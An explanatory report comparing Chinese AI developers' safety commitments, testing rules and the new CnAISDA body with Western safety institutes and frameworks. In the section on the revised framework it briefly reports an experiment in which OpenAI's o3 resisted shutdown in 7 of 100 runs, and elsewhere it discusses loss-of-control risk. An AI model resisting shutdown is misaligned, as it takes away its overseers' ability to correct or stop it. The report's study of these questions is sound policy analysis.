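# Chinese AI developers' safety commitments and China's new AI safety bodies, 2024–2026

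## Who makes and checks AI safety promises in China

AI safety commitments are companies' public promises about how they will test, restrict and, if necessary, withhold their AI models. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a voluntary set of them. Two months later leading Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies in Britain, the United States and elsewhere that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. Risk frameworks and government documents followed, and by late 2026 some Chinese developers had published safety tests and altered the release of a model. Observers disagree about what explains these steps. Chinese and Western actors may be coming to fear the same severe risks and to act on them in similar ways (convergence), or Chinese companies and officials may have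 adopted safety language and institutions chiefly for diplomatic standing or reputation (positioning). Both could be true, even of a single company.

### Vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category when others improve.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, but it has no agreed threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of six large American developers, sets it at severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The British government's risk register classifies events with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. Developers mostly worry about three areas. First, a model might help someone with little training build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Second,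 it might help attackers break into critical infrastructure. The third area is the behaviour of the AI system itself, which has no historical precedent and no settled method of assessment.

The most extreme risk in that last area is loss of control, when people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Chinese scientists were writing about this risk before the summits, so the idea did not reach China from the West through them. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces it to a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, the director of a large state-backed laboratory. The paper described a system that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and predicted catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. Gao is also the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the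 Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. This shows that he had access to the leadership, but not that they agreed with him, and in 2024 Gao himself described human-level general AI as a distant possibility.

Many leading Chinese models are released with open weights, which means the developer publishes the numbers the model acquired in training, and anyone can download the model and change it. The developer can't recall the model afterward, and any filters (guardrails) around the developer's own service don't apply to downloaded copies. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Chinese standards experts now list two dangers of open weights: flaws in a base model spread to everything that others build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes.

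The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection against a runaway system, hackers or politically unwelcome text. Sheehan notes that senior leaders spoke for years of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Context sometimes shows which meaning is intended. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major party meeting, called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while online content had its own section. Sheehan infers that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The official explainer published with the plenum's decision was less clear, and mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms.

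### The Seoul Commitments

By mid-2024 a few Western developers had begun to publish frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as usually having two thresholds. A model crosses the first when tests show that it could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards, for example by giving a novice real help with a chemical weapon. The second is whether the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer is supposed to restrict or stop the model's release or further training.

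The Seoul Commitments made this practice a shared promise. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), among the signatories, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight undertakings. Signatories are to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and say in advance what they will do when a model reaches one. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Each company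 was to publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A signatory may also withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information. Still, unlike a general statement of concern, the promise lets outsiders check on a known date whether the framework exists.

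Two months before Zhipu signed, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had joined Chinese and Western scientists in a statement on red lines for frontier AI. It is unclear why no other Chinese company signed at the time. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he cautions against reading their absence as lack of interest. On 7 February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, had since signed, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

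According to AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and compliance was patchy worldwide. Western developers did better on paper, and more than a dozen companies had published frameworks by June 2025. The Western record is not a high standard, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

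### The Chinese actors

The state is more closely involved in AI safety promises in China than in the West, and several state bodies have a role. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules. The other bodies mostly write standards, run tests or bring companies together.

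| Actor | Function | Superior |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of the internet, data and AI; decides whether a chatbot may open to the public | The Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| TC260 | National committee that drafts cybersecurity standards and many AI standards | CAC in practice; on paper, the national standards body |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) | Industrial uses of AI; co-signs CAC's AI rules and does technical work behind them | The State Council, China's cabinet |
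| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank; has tested AI systems for companies since 2018 | The industry ministry |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Industry group; organised the December 2024 Commitments | CAICT leads it, with guidance from the industry ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI research, including tests for dangerous abilities | Shanghai's city government, which funds it |
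| Concordia AI | Research, consulting and model testing on AI safety | None; a social enterprise in Beijing |

AIIA is a broad trade body that had more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. Still, Singer points out that recommendations from its working groups in 2019 and 2020, which accompanied a "self-discipline" pledge, became the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs an AIIA text may therefore be signing an early version of its future obligations. Concordia AI both works in this field and reports on it in English, so its accounts are well informed but come from an interested party.

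*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble safety institutes, found the most relevant technical work at CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. One of the laboratory's test sets, SALAD-Bench, covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Neither CAICT nor the laboratory can stop a model's release. The survey concluded that if anyone in China blocked a model on safety grounds, it would probably be CAC, which is also the country's chief online censor. In 2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* described Beijing as still lacking an evaluator of frontier risk with clear authority, and found similar confusion in Washington.

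### What the binding rules test for

Chinese developers were already subject to compulsory testing when they made their voluntary promises. Interim measures of July 2023 require developers to register with the government any chatbot or image generator that is open to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) compares the process to licensing. The developer first runs a safety assessment using a bank of test questions, then gives regulators access to the model before launch so that they can check the answers themselves. Regulators at both the provincial and national levels must then approve it. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

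The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a national standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, cover every language the service supports, and update the bank at least monthly. This is more than any Western government required of a chatbot at the time, but most of the questions concern what the model may say. The standard lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar in any country, but the first group is violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability. A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

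The effect is visible in products. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and instead praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some, but added government-sponsored initiatives and a reminder about national unity.

TC260 did consider catastrophic risk when it was writing the tests. Its technical document of February 2024, the forerunner of the national standard, encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement by AI systems. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the document prescribed no test for these risks, and that the first draft of the national standard, three months later, left the passage out. TC260 may have had nothing testable to include. In 2024, a model could pass every compulsory check in China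 without anyone checking whether it gave users help with pathogens.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 Commitments also helped develop the content standard. The China Media Project concludes that they probably understand safety as the party does, with political security first. The overlap doesn't establish this, because a company has to satisfy the censor to do business at all, and its engineers may have other safety concerns too. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also notes that it is unclear how far companies rushing to build new models will follow the standards, whose full texts often appear months late.

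The official tests have also widened since. Sheehan's 2026 guide says that over roughly the previous two years, CAC and the bodies under it began to address psychological harm, AI-aided cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and extreme risks entered state guidance. TC260 now has a working group for AI safety, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has added frontier risks to its own safety benchmark.

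### R1 and the race

In January 2025 DeepSeek, until then a little-known start-up, released R1, an open-weight model that competed with o1, a leading model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. President Trump had just announced Stargate, a private venture to build AI infrastructure, and the American company Scale AI told him in a full-page advertisement that "America must win the AI war." Singer recounts that China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to comment on the government's annual work report, and that Beijing announced an $8.2 billion AI fund. DeepSeek had signed the December 2024 Commitments only weeks before R1's release. Whether it meant them was now a political question, because the answer affects what the United States should do. If Chinese developers are sincere, an American company that accepts limits on its own models gives up less than it fears and common standards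 are worth negotiating, but if they are not, the same limits give a rival an advantage. People in Washington who want AI regulation and people who oppose it both have a stake in the answer, which is a reason to treat confident claims from either with some care.

### A yardstick

Nobody outside these companies can observe sincerity directly. What outsiders can observe is conduct, and some conduct costs more than other conduct. Four steps, in rising order of cost, serve as a yardstick:

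1. stating a concern, by signing a pledge or naming a risk in a document;
2. setting up procedures, such as thresholds, a safety team or a testing body;
3. publishing test results, including unflattering ones;
4. changing or delaying a product because of what the tests found.

The later steps are stronger evidence because a company that did not care about safety would be less willing to take them. Almost anyone can make a statement. For example, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a text on frontier risks from a November 2023 summit in Britain. Sheehan observes that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had often voiced fear of exclusion from international rule-making. They had good reason to sign whether or not they were worried about frontier risks. Procedures take money and staff, though they can exist mainly on paper, and a government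 can found an institute partly to gain a seat at a meeting. A published test result gives critics and competitors something to use against the company. A company that delays loses revenue and, in a race, its position.

None of these steps proves that a company is committed to safety. Companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely because a good score helps sell the product, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. When CAICT published the first round of its safety benchmark in 2024, covering eight models and 7,343 questions, it left the scores anonymous, so readers could not tell which developers had done badly. Product changes can also have several motives. A developer that keeps its weights private may be guarding against misuse, trying to make customers pay for access, or obeying a regulator. Some changes have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, such as those that made chatbots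 sidestep the question about Uyghur culture and left them somewhat less useful.

Concordia AI notes that Chinese companies disclose little about their internal safety practices, so a lack of published tests is only weak evidence that a developer ran none. When a developer delays or alters a model, it helps to know what its tests had found beforehand and whether it kept to that decision after a competitor released a similar model.

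## The December 2024 AI Safety Commitments

In the December 2024 AI Safety Commitments, Chinese AI companies made promises that included setting up safety teams and testing their models before release. The value of these promises depends on how specific they are and whether the companies kept them.

### Origins

The Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. Seven months later, most of China's large AI developers signed a set of domestic commitments. CAICT drafted them and issued them through AIIA, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the announcement to 24 December 2024 and describes the commitments as the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

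Singer believes the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the timing fits a pattern. China often launches a domestic project in party language before it joins an international one, because an idea has more lasting legitimacy in Chinese policy if it has traceable Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

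If Singer is right that the December text was a step towards the Seoul commitments, more Chinese companies would be expected to have followed Zhipu in signing them. Two did in February 2025, but the other 14 apparently have not. CAICT counted 20 Seoul signatories in September 2025, which equals the original 16 plus the two Chinese and two American companies that joined that February. For most Chinese developers, the domestic text has so far been a substitute for the international one.

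In the preamble, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces in English, the companies write that "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community". This fits the positioning explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a company that feared its own models would also want people to trust it.

### Who signed

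The 17 first signatories are a mixed group:

- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, the last through its cloud company, Volcano Engine;
- the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360;
- the state telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary.

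China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists nine leading Chinese AI companies, and all except Moonshot and StepFun signed the commitments. Moonshot's absence was notable even then, since Singer named it in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek as the maker of a reasoning model that could compete with OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's and StepFun's reasons for not signing are not known.

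By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22. CAICT doesn't name the five newcomers, so Moonshot or StepFun may be among them. There is no sign that AIIA added more companies or changed the text later in 2026.

The range of signatories probably affected the content of the commitments. Much of the text is about protecting networks and customer data, which matters to the telecoms operators and the security company that signed. Those companies have little reason to promise anything about models that could help build a pathogen.

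### What the six commitments ask

Under Commitment I, which covers organisation, signatories agree to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and manage risk from development through deployment, with clear procedures for identifying and reducing it. They also agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take "appropriate" measures when they release models openly.

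Both phrases leave nearly everything to the company. A baseline could be a limit on acceptable danger, and so a kind of threshold, or just a minimum standard of protection. The commitments also don't require a company to say what it will do if a model falls short. The line on open releases matters for developers such as DeepSeek, but it gives no example of an appropriate measure. A developer could test how easily others can retrain its model for harmful purposes, or it could only attach a licence that forbids misuse.

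Under Commitment II, signatories are to test models before each release or update, using red-teaming specialists, who act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. For large models, they should give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities are mostly commercial. The clause clearly covers a chatbot that gives a bank's customers bad advice about loans, but it leaves the red team to decide whether to test if a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. Signatories don't have to publish their results, and by September 2026 the nine leading developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of their releases, according to China Economic Review.

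Commitments III and IV are the most concrete part of the text, and they mostly cover ordinary information security. For data, companies promise to watch for poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted material into a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt the data their services handle, restrict access to it, and prevent models from leaking business secrets or users' private information. For infrastructure, they promise to monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems, regularly test their defenses by trying to break in, and decide in advance who is responsible for what in an incident. These measures are useful, but a company could take all of them without considering catastrophic risk.

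Commitment V covers transparency. Companies are to disclose how they govern safety and describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They are also to warn the public of potential risks, whether in model documentation, service agreements or elsewhere. A paragraph in the terms of service would arguably be enough for this warning.

In Commitment VI, on research, signatories promise to study risks in new applications and share their findings publicly. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots or other machines that AI controls. "Uncontrollable" is the document's only allusion to loss of control, and signatories promise only to study the problem, not to hold back a system because of it.

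### Compared with Seoul

The two texts, both archived by AGORA, differ as follows.

| | December 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with special attention to large ones | Only frontier AI |
| Risk thresholds | None; each company sets its own "baselines" | Yes, with an explanation and specific examples |
| Promise not to develop or deploy | No | Yes, if the company cannot keep a severe risk below its threshold |
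| Published safety framework | No, though companies disclose their safety measures | Yes |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Red-teaming | Yes, before each release or update | Yes, for severe and novel threats |
| Outside testing | No | Outside red-teaming; other outside evaluation "as appropriate" |
| Theft of model weights | Not mentioned | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders |
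| Training and user data | Detailed promises | Not mentioned |
| Open releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | Not mentioned |
| Biological, chemical or cyber weapons | Not named | Not named |

Singer found a "strong resemblance" between the Chinese commitments and the Seoul text. He is right about part of the Seoul text. It has eight numbered undertakings and an introductory paragraph on current good practice, in which companies promise to red-team their models, report capabilities and limitations, research risks, and build AI that helps with the world's great challenges. The Chinese commitments include nearly all of these promises, some almost word for word. They also roughly match two of the numbered undertakings, on managing risk throughout a model's life and on assigning responsibility for it.

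However, the December commitments omit the undertakings that were new in the Seoul commitments. Chinese signatories don't have to say what level of danger they would refuse to accept, promise to stop if a model reached it, or publish a framework by a set date. Even on red-teaming, the two texts are less alike than they seem. Singer writes that both have companies test for severe threats, but only the Seoul text contains those words or anything like them.

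Singer acknowledges that the Seoul commitments are fundamentally about red lines and that the Chinese text is not. He attributes the difference to Beijing's desire for AI to lift growth and its wish not to appear to be overregulating again after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Concordia AI says only that the Seoul commitments put "greater emphasis" on thresholds, which understates the difference unless the Chinese text's undefined baselines count as thresholds.

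Ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission. When CAICT wrote to the signatories in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which are built around thresholds. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advises developers to adopt criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept. It uses Alibaba to illustrate ordinary safety goals, such as protecting personal information and controlling content, but OpenAI to illustrate frontier risk criteria. If a Chinese company had published comparable criteria by then, CAICT would have had good reason to cite it.

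### What the companies disclosed

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI took the request as a sign of serious intent, and organisers of voluntary pledges often do less to follow up.

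In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, which AIIA published on a website. That is an average of about 2.4 practices per company for six commitments, which suggests selective reporting. According to CAICT, the topics included team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. At least some companies had therefore reported setting up procedures, the second step on the yardstick.

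CAICT's report also gives examples of signatories' work, which may or may not be among the 43 practices. China Mobile issued an internal guide to AI security risks. Tencent and Alibaba set up bodies to govern AI safety. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses, and iFlytek checked the code of its model-training platform for flaws that would let intruders in. Most of this work addresses Commitments I and IV, and none of the examples involves testing whether a model could help someone cause mass harm.

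Nobody seems to have checked the companies' disclosures. CAICT writes that industry could "in future" verify them through trials in controlled settings and cooperation with third parties. CAICT drafted the commitments, so it has a stake in the project's success, and in the same report it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help.

CAICT's voluntary testing programme, run with AIIA, is the closest thing to an outside check. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a July 2025 round that tested 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, all of which signed the commitments. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It again left most results anonymous, which put little pressure on companies to keep their commitments. For 2026,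 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results.

A foreign assessment a year after the disclosures was unfavourable. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute called on Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a governance structure. This is close to what they had already agreed to do under Commitment V. If the three were among the 18 companies, either their disclosures were too limited to satisfy the institute or its researchers did not count them.

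### A second round?

CAICT and other institutions presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese technology news site ITHome carried it on 30 July. Commitments I to V are almost unchanged. A new Commitment VII adds international cooperation: taking part in global discussions of AI safety, sharing experience of managing risks, and teaching the public about AI.

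The main change is in Commitment VI. Signatories now commit to assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to preventing its abuse in high-risk scenarios. This is closer to Western concerns about weapons and cyberattacks than anything in the first version. But the revision also removed the reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which was the first version's only hint of loss of control. AI Frontiers described the new text as a slight expansion with marginally more emphasis on frontier risks, which is correct for misuse but not for loss of control.

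The deletion may have been just tidying. CAICT was still interested in the subject six months later, when its report described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. The report ended by discussing AI that might surpass human intelligence.

The English version of the Framework also differs slightly from the Chinese. It describes self-discipline as the foundation for "the trust of the international community", where the Chinese describes it as the key to winning the trust of society. A translator's word choice is weak evidence, but the English wording was evidently chosen with foreign readers in mind.

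AI Frontiers treated the Framework as a second round of commitments and said DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. In a published comment, a reader called this highly misleading, arguing that the Framework was just AIIA's plan for future follow-up work, so no company had signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed how they carried out the first round.

The Framework was issued in the name of the members of CnAISDA, the body that Chinese institutions launched as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's list of founding members consists of universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, and includes none of the 17 companies. CAICT reports that companies signed the December text but does not report any signing the Framework. The Framework probably had no list of company signatories, so the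 absence of DeepSeek's name is not evidence that the company had become less committed to safety.

The Framework is better described as a set of promises, in the same form as the originals, than as a "work plan". CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to put them into practice through disclosure and testing. As of January 2026, CAICT was still describing the companies' pledge in terms of the original six commitments. Its report doesn't name the 18 companies that made disclosures, so whether DeepSeek was among them is unclear from the report.

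A Chinese document with real thresholds appeared at the same conference, but it came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which has signed the commitments.

### The Chinese companies on the Seoul list

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments with very little publicity. The British government added them to the list on its website on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended events around the summit, reports that the organisers made no public announcement and calls this unusually low-profile. The government added Nvidia and Magic in the same way, so the lack of publicity was not specific to the Chinese companies.

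MiniMax and 01.AI also had only three days to publish the safety frameworks due by the summit. Both missed the deadline, as did Zhipu, which had had almost nine months. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers concluded that no Chinese signatory had kept its promise. That is the latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the framework of Zhipu, now Z.ai, as published, with implementation in progress. By July 2026, the institute listed it as not published. The later entry is more credible because it agrees with AI Frontiers and because the institute's first recommendation to Z.ai is to publish a full framework. The earlier entry may have been based on something less than a full framework.

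Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, went further in public than any of his Western counterparts when he signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Of the nine companies in the institute's index, Z.ai is the only one whose leadership signed. Yet the company had still not published the document it promised in Seoul, in which it would have had to say at what point it would stop. Zhang may well be sincere, but calling for a ban that would bind every developer is a much smaller sacrifice for Z.ai than setting a threshold that binds only itself.

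Mistral, the French developer, signed at Seoul and hasn't published a framework either. The Seoul text covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer some months behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to report, although it would then have difficulty explaining why it signed.

Western companies that published frameworks have since weakened their promise to hold back a dangerous model, a promise the Chinese text does not contain. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes have narrowed the largest difference between the two texts, though the Western companies still publish far more than any Chinese signatory.

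## The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes at the Paris summit in February 2025, which was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. On 11 February, at an official side event, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The organisers said it would represent China in talks and joint work with other countries' institutes. They did not say who would run it, how much funding it had or whether it would test models.

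### Name and members

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and uses "association" instead of "network". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study of the organisation, suggests that its founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. "Association" may also have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

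These explanations are plausible, but the organisers did not use the English name consistently. Their own account of the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025), puts development first in the headline and uses both versions in the text. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became CnAISDA's main public advocate, called it a "Network" in an English-language article the next day. Development would probably have been in the name in any case, because balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, as Stanford University's DigiChina project notes in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

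"Network" is the better description of the structure, since CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and phone number CnAISDA uses;
- Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped organise the launch;
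- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry.

CCID stands out among the members because it has little record in AI safety and does part of its work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for more than 20 other organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Or it may represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name and balance the members who worry about safety.

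No AI company is a member, and neither is CAC, the main regulator. It was unclear at first which part of the government backed CnAISDA. China had sent a vice premier to Paris as Xi's special envoy, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the official delegation as low-key, and academics presented the new body. The organisers claimed government support, while MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called the association "semi-governmental".

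### The people behind it

CnAISDA's website named ten experts at the launch but no director. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, gives the group scientific credibility. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. In 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans were creating a more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He had co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level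 cyberattack methods within a year.

Xue Lan, who chaired the launch, is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua and an adviser to the State Council. Xue also chaired the advisory body that wrote China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which call for AI to remain under human control. Xue and Yao were co-authors of a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. The other experts include Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei Kai of CAICT.

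Fu Ying does not appear on CnAISDA's website but introduced the association to foreign readers in an English-language article in the *South China Morning Post*. Fu urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. Fu also disagreed with Bengio, who has warned about releasing the most powerful models openly. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited China, because DeepSeek had released its open model R1 three weeks earlier.

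### From Bletchley to Paris

Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s, but they had no institution to represent them abroad. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that these announcements gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts a model and a reason to create their own institute.

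The idea became public in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, raised it on a panel at BAAI's annual conference. Several Chinese participants responded enthusiastically. A month later the Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The plenum's decision did not mention an institute, but a senior official from Jiangsu province then called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models under control. Some in the field took the plenum as a sign that the leadership might back them.

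Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and in September showed a slide at the United Nations with almost exactly the name that CnAISDA later took. In November, experts in Beijing were still telling DigiChina that no official counterpart existed. The role went to a coalition rather than to any one group. Canada, France and India had also divided the job among existing organisations.

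At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to build an international network of AI safety institutes. China attended the summit but was not part of that group. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals.

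It is not known why China was outside the network. DigiChina reports three guesses: that the Chinese bureaucracy was too slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded countries, and that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The struggle over who would lead a Chinese institute fits the first guess. But France was a founding member two months before it announced its own institute, so a country evidently did not need one to join. Bureaucratic delay therefore cannot be the whole explanation, which makes it more likely that politics played a part on one side or both.

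### Compared with the British and American institutes

The British and American bodies have both changed their names since 2023. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025.

| | Britain | United States | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government body | Government body | Coalition of eight institutions; exact tie to the government unclear |
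| Tests of its own | Yes | Yes | None known, though some members run tests |
| Access to models before release | Yes, from some developers by agreement | Yes, from some developers by agreement | None known |
| Power to block a release | None when founded | None when founded | None known |

The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA has published no staff or budget figures. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had dedicated employees, research teams or money, and in October AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own. Members presumably pay for its events and lend it people, but the amounts are not public.

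The American institute had a less secure start than the British one. Its founding director resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and for months it was unclear whether the institute would survive. It kept many core functions under the new name. The United States had promised the international network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled.

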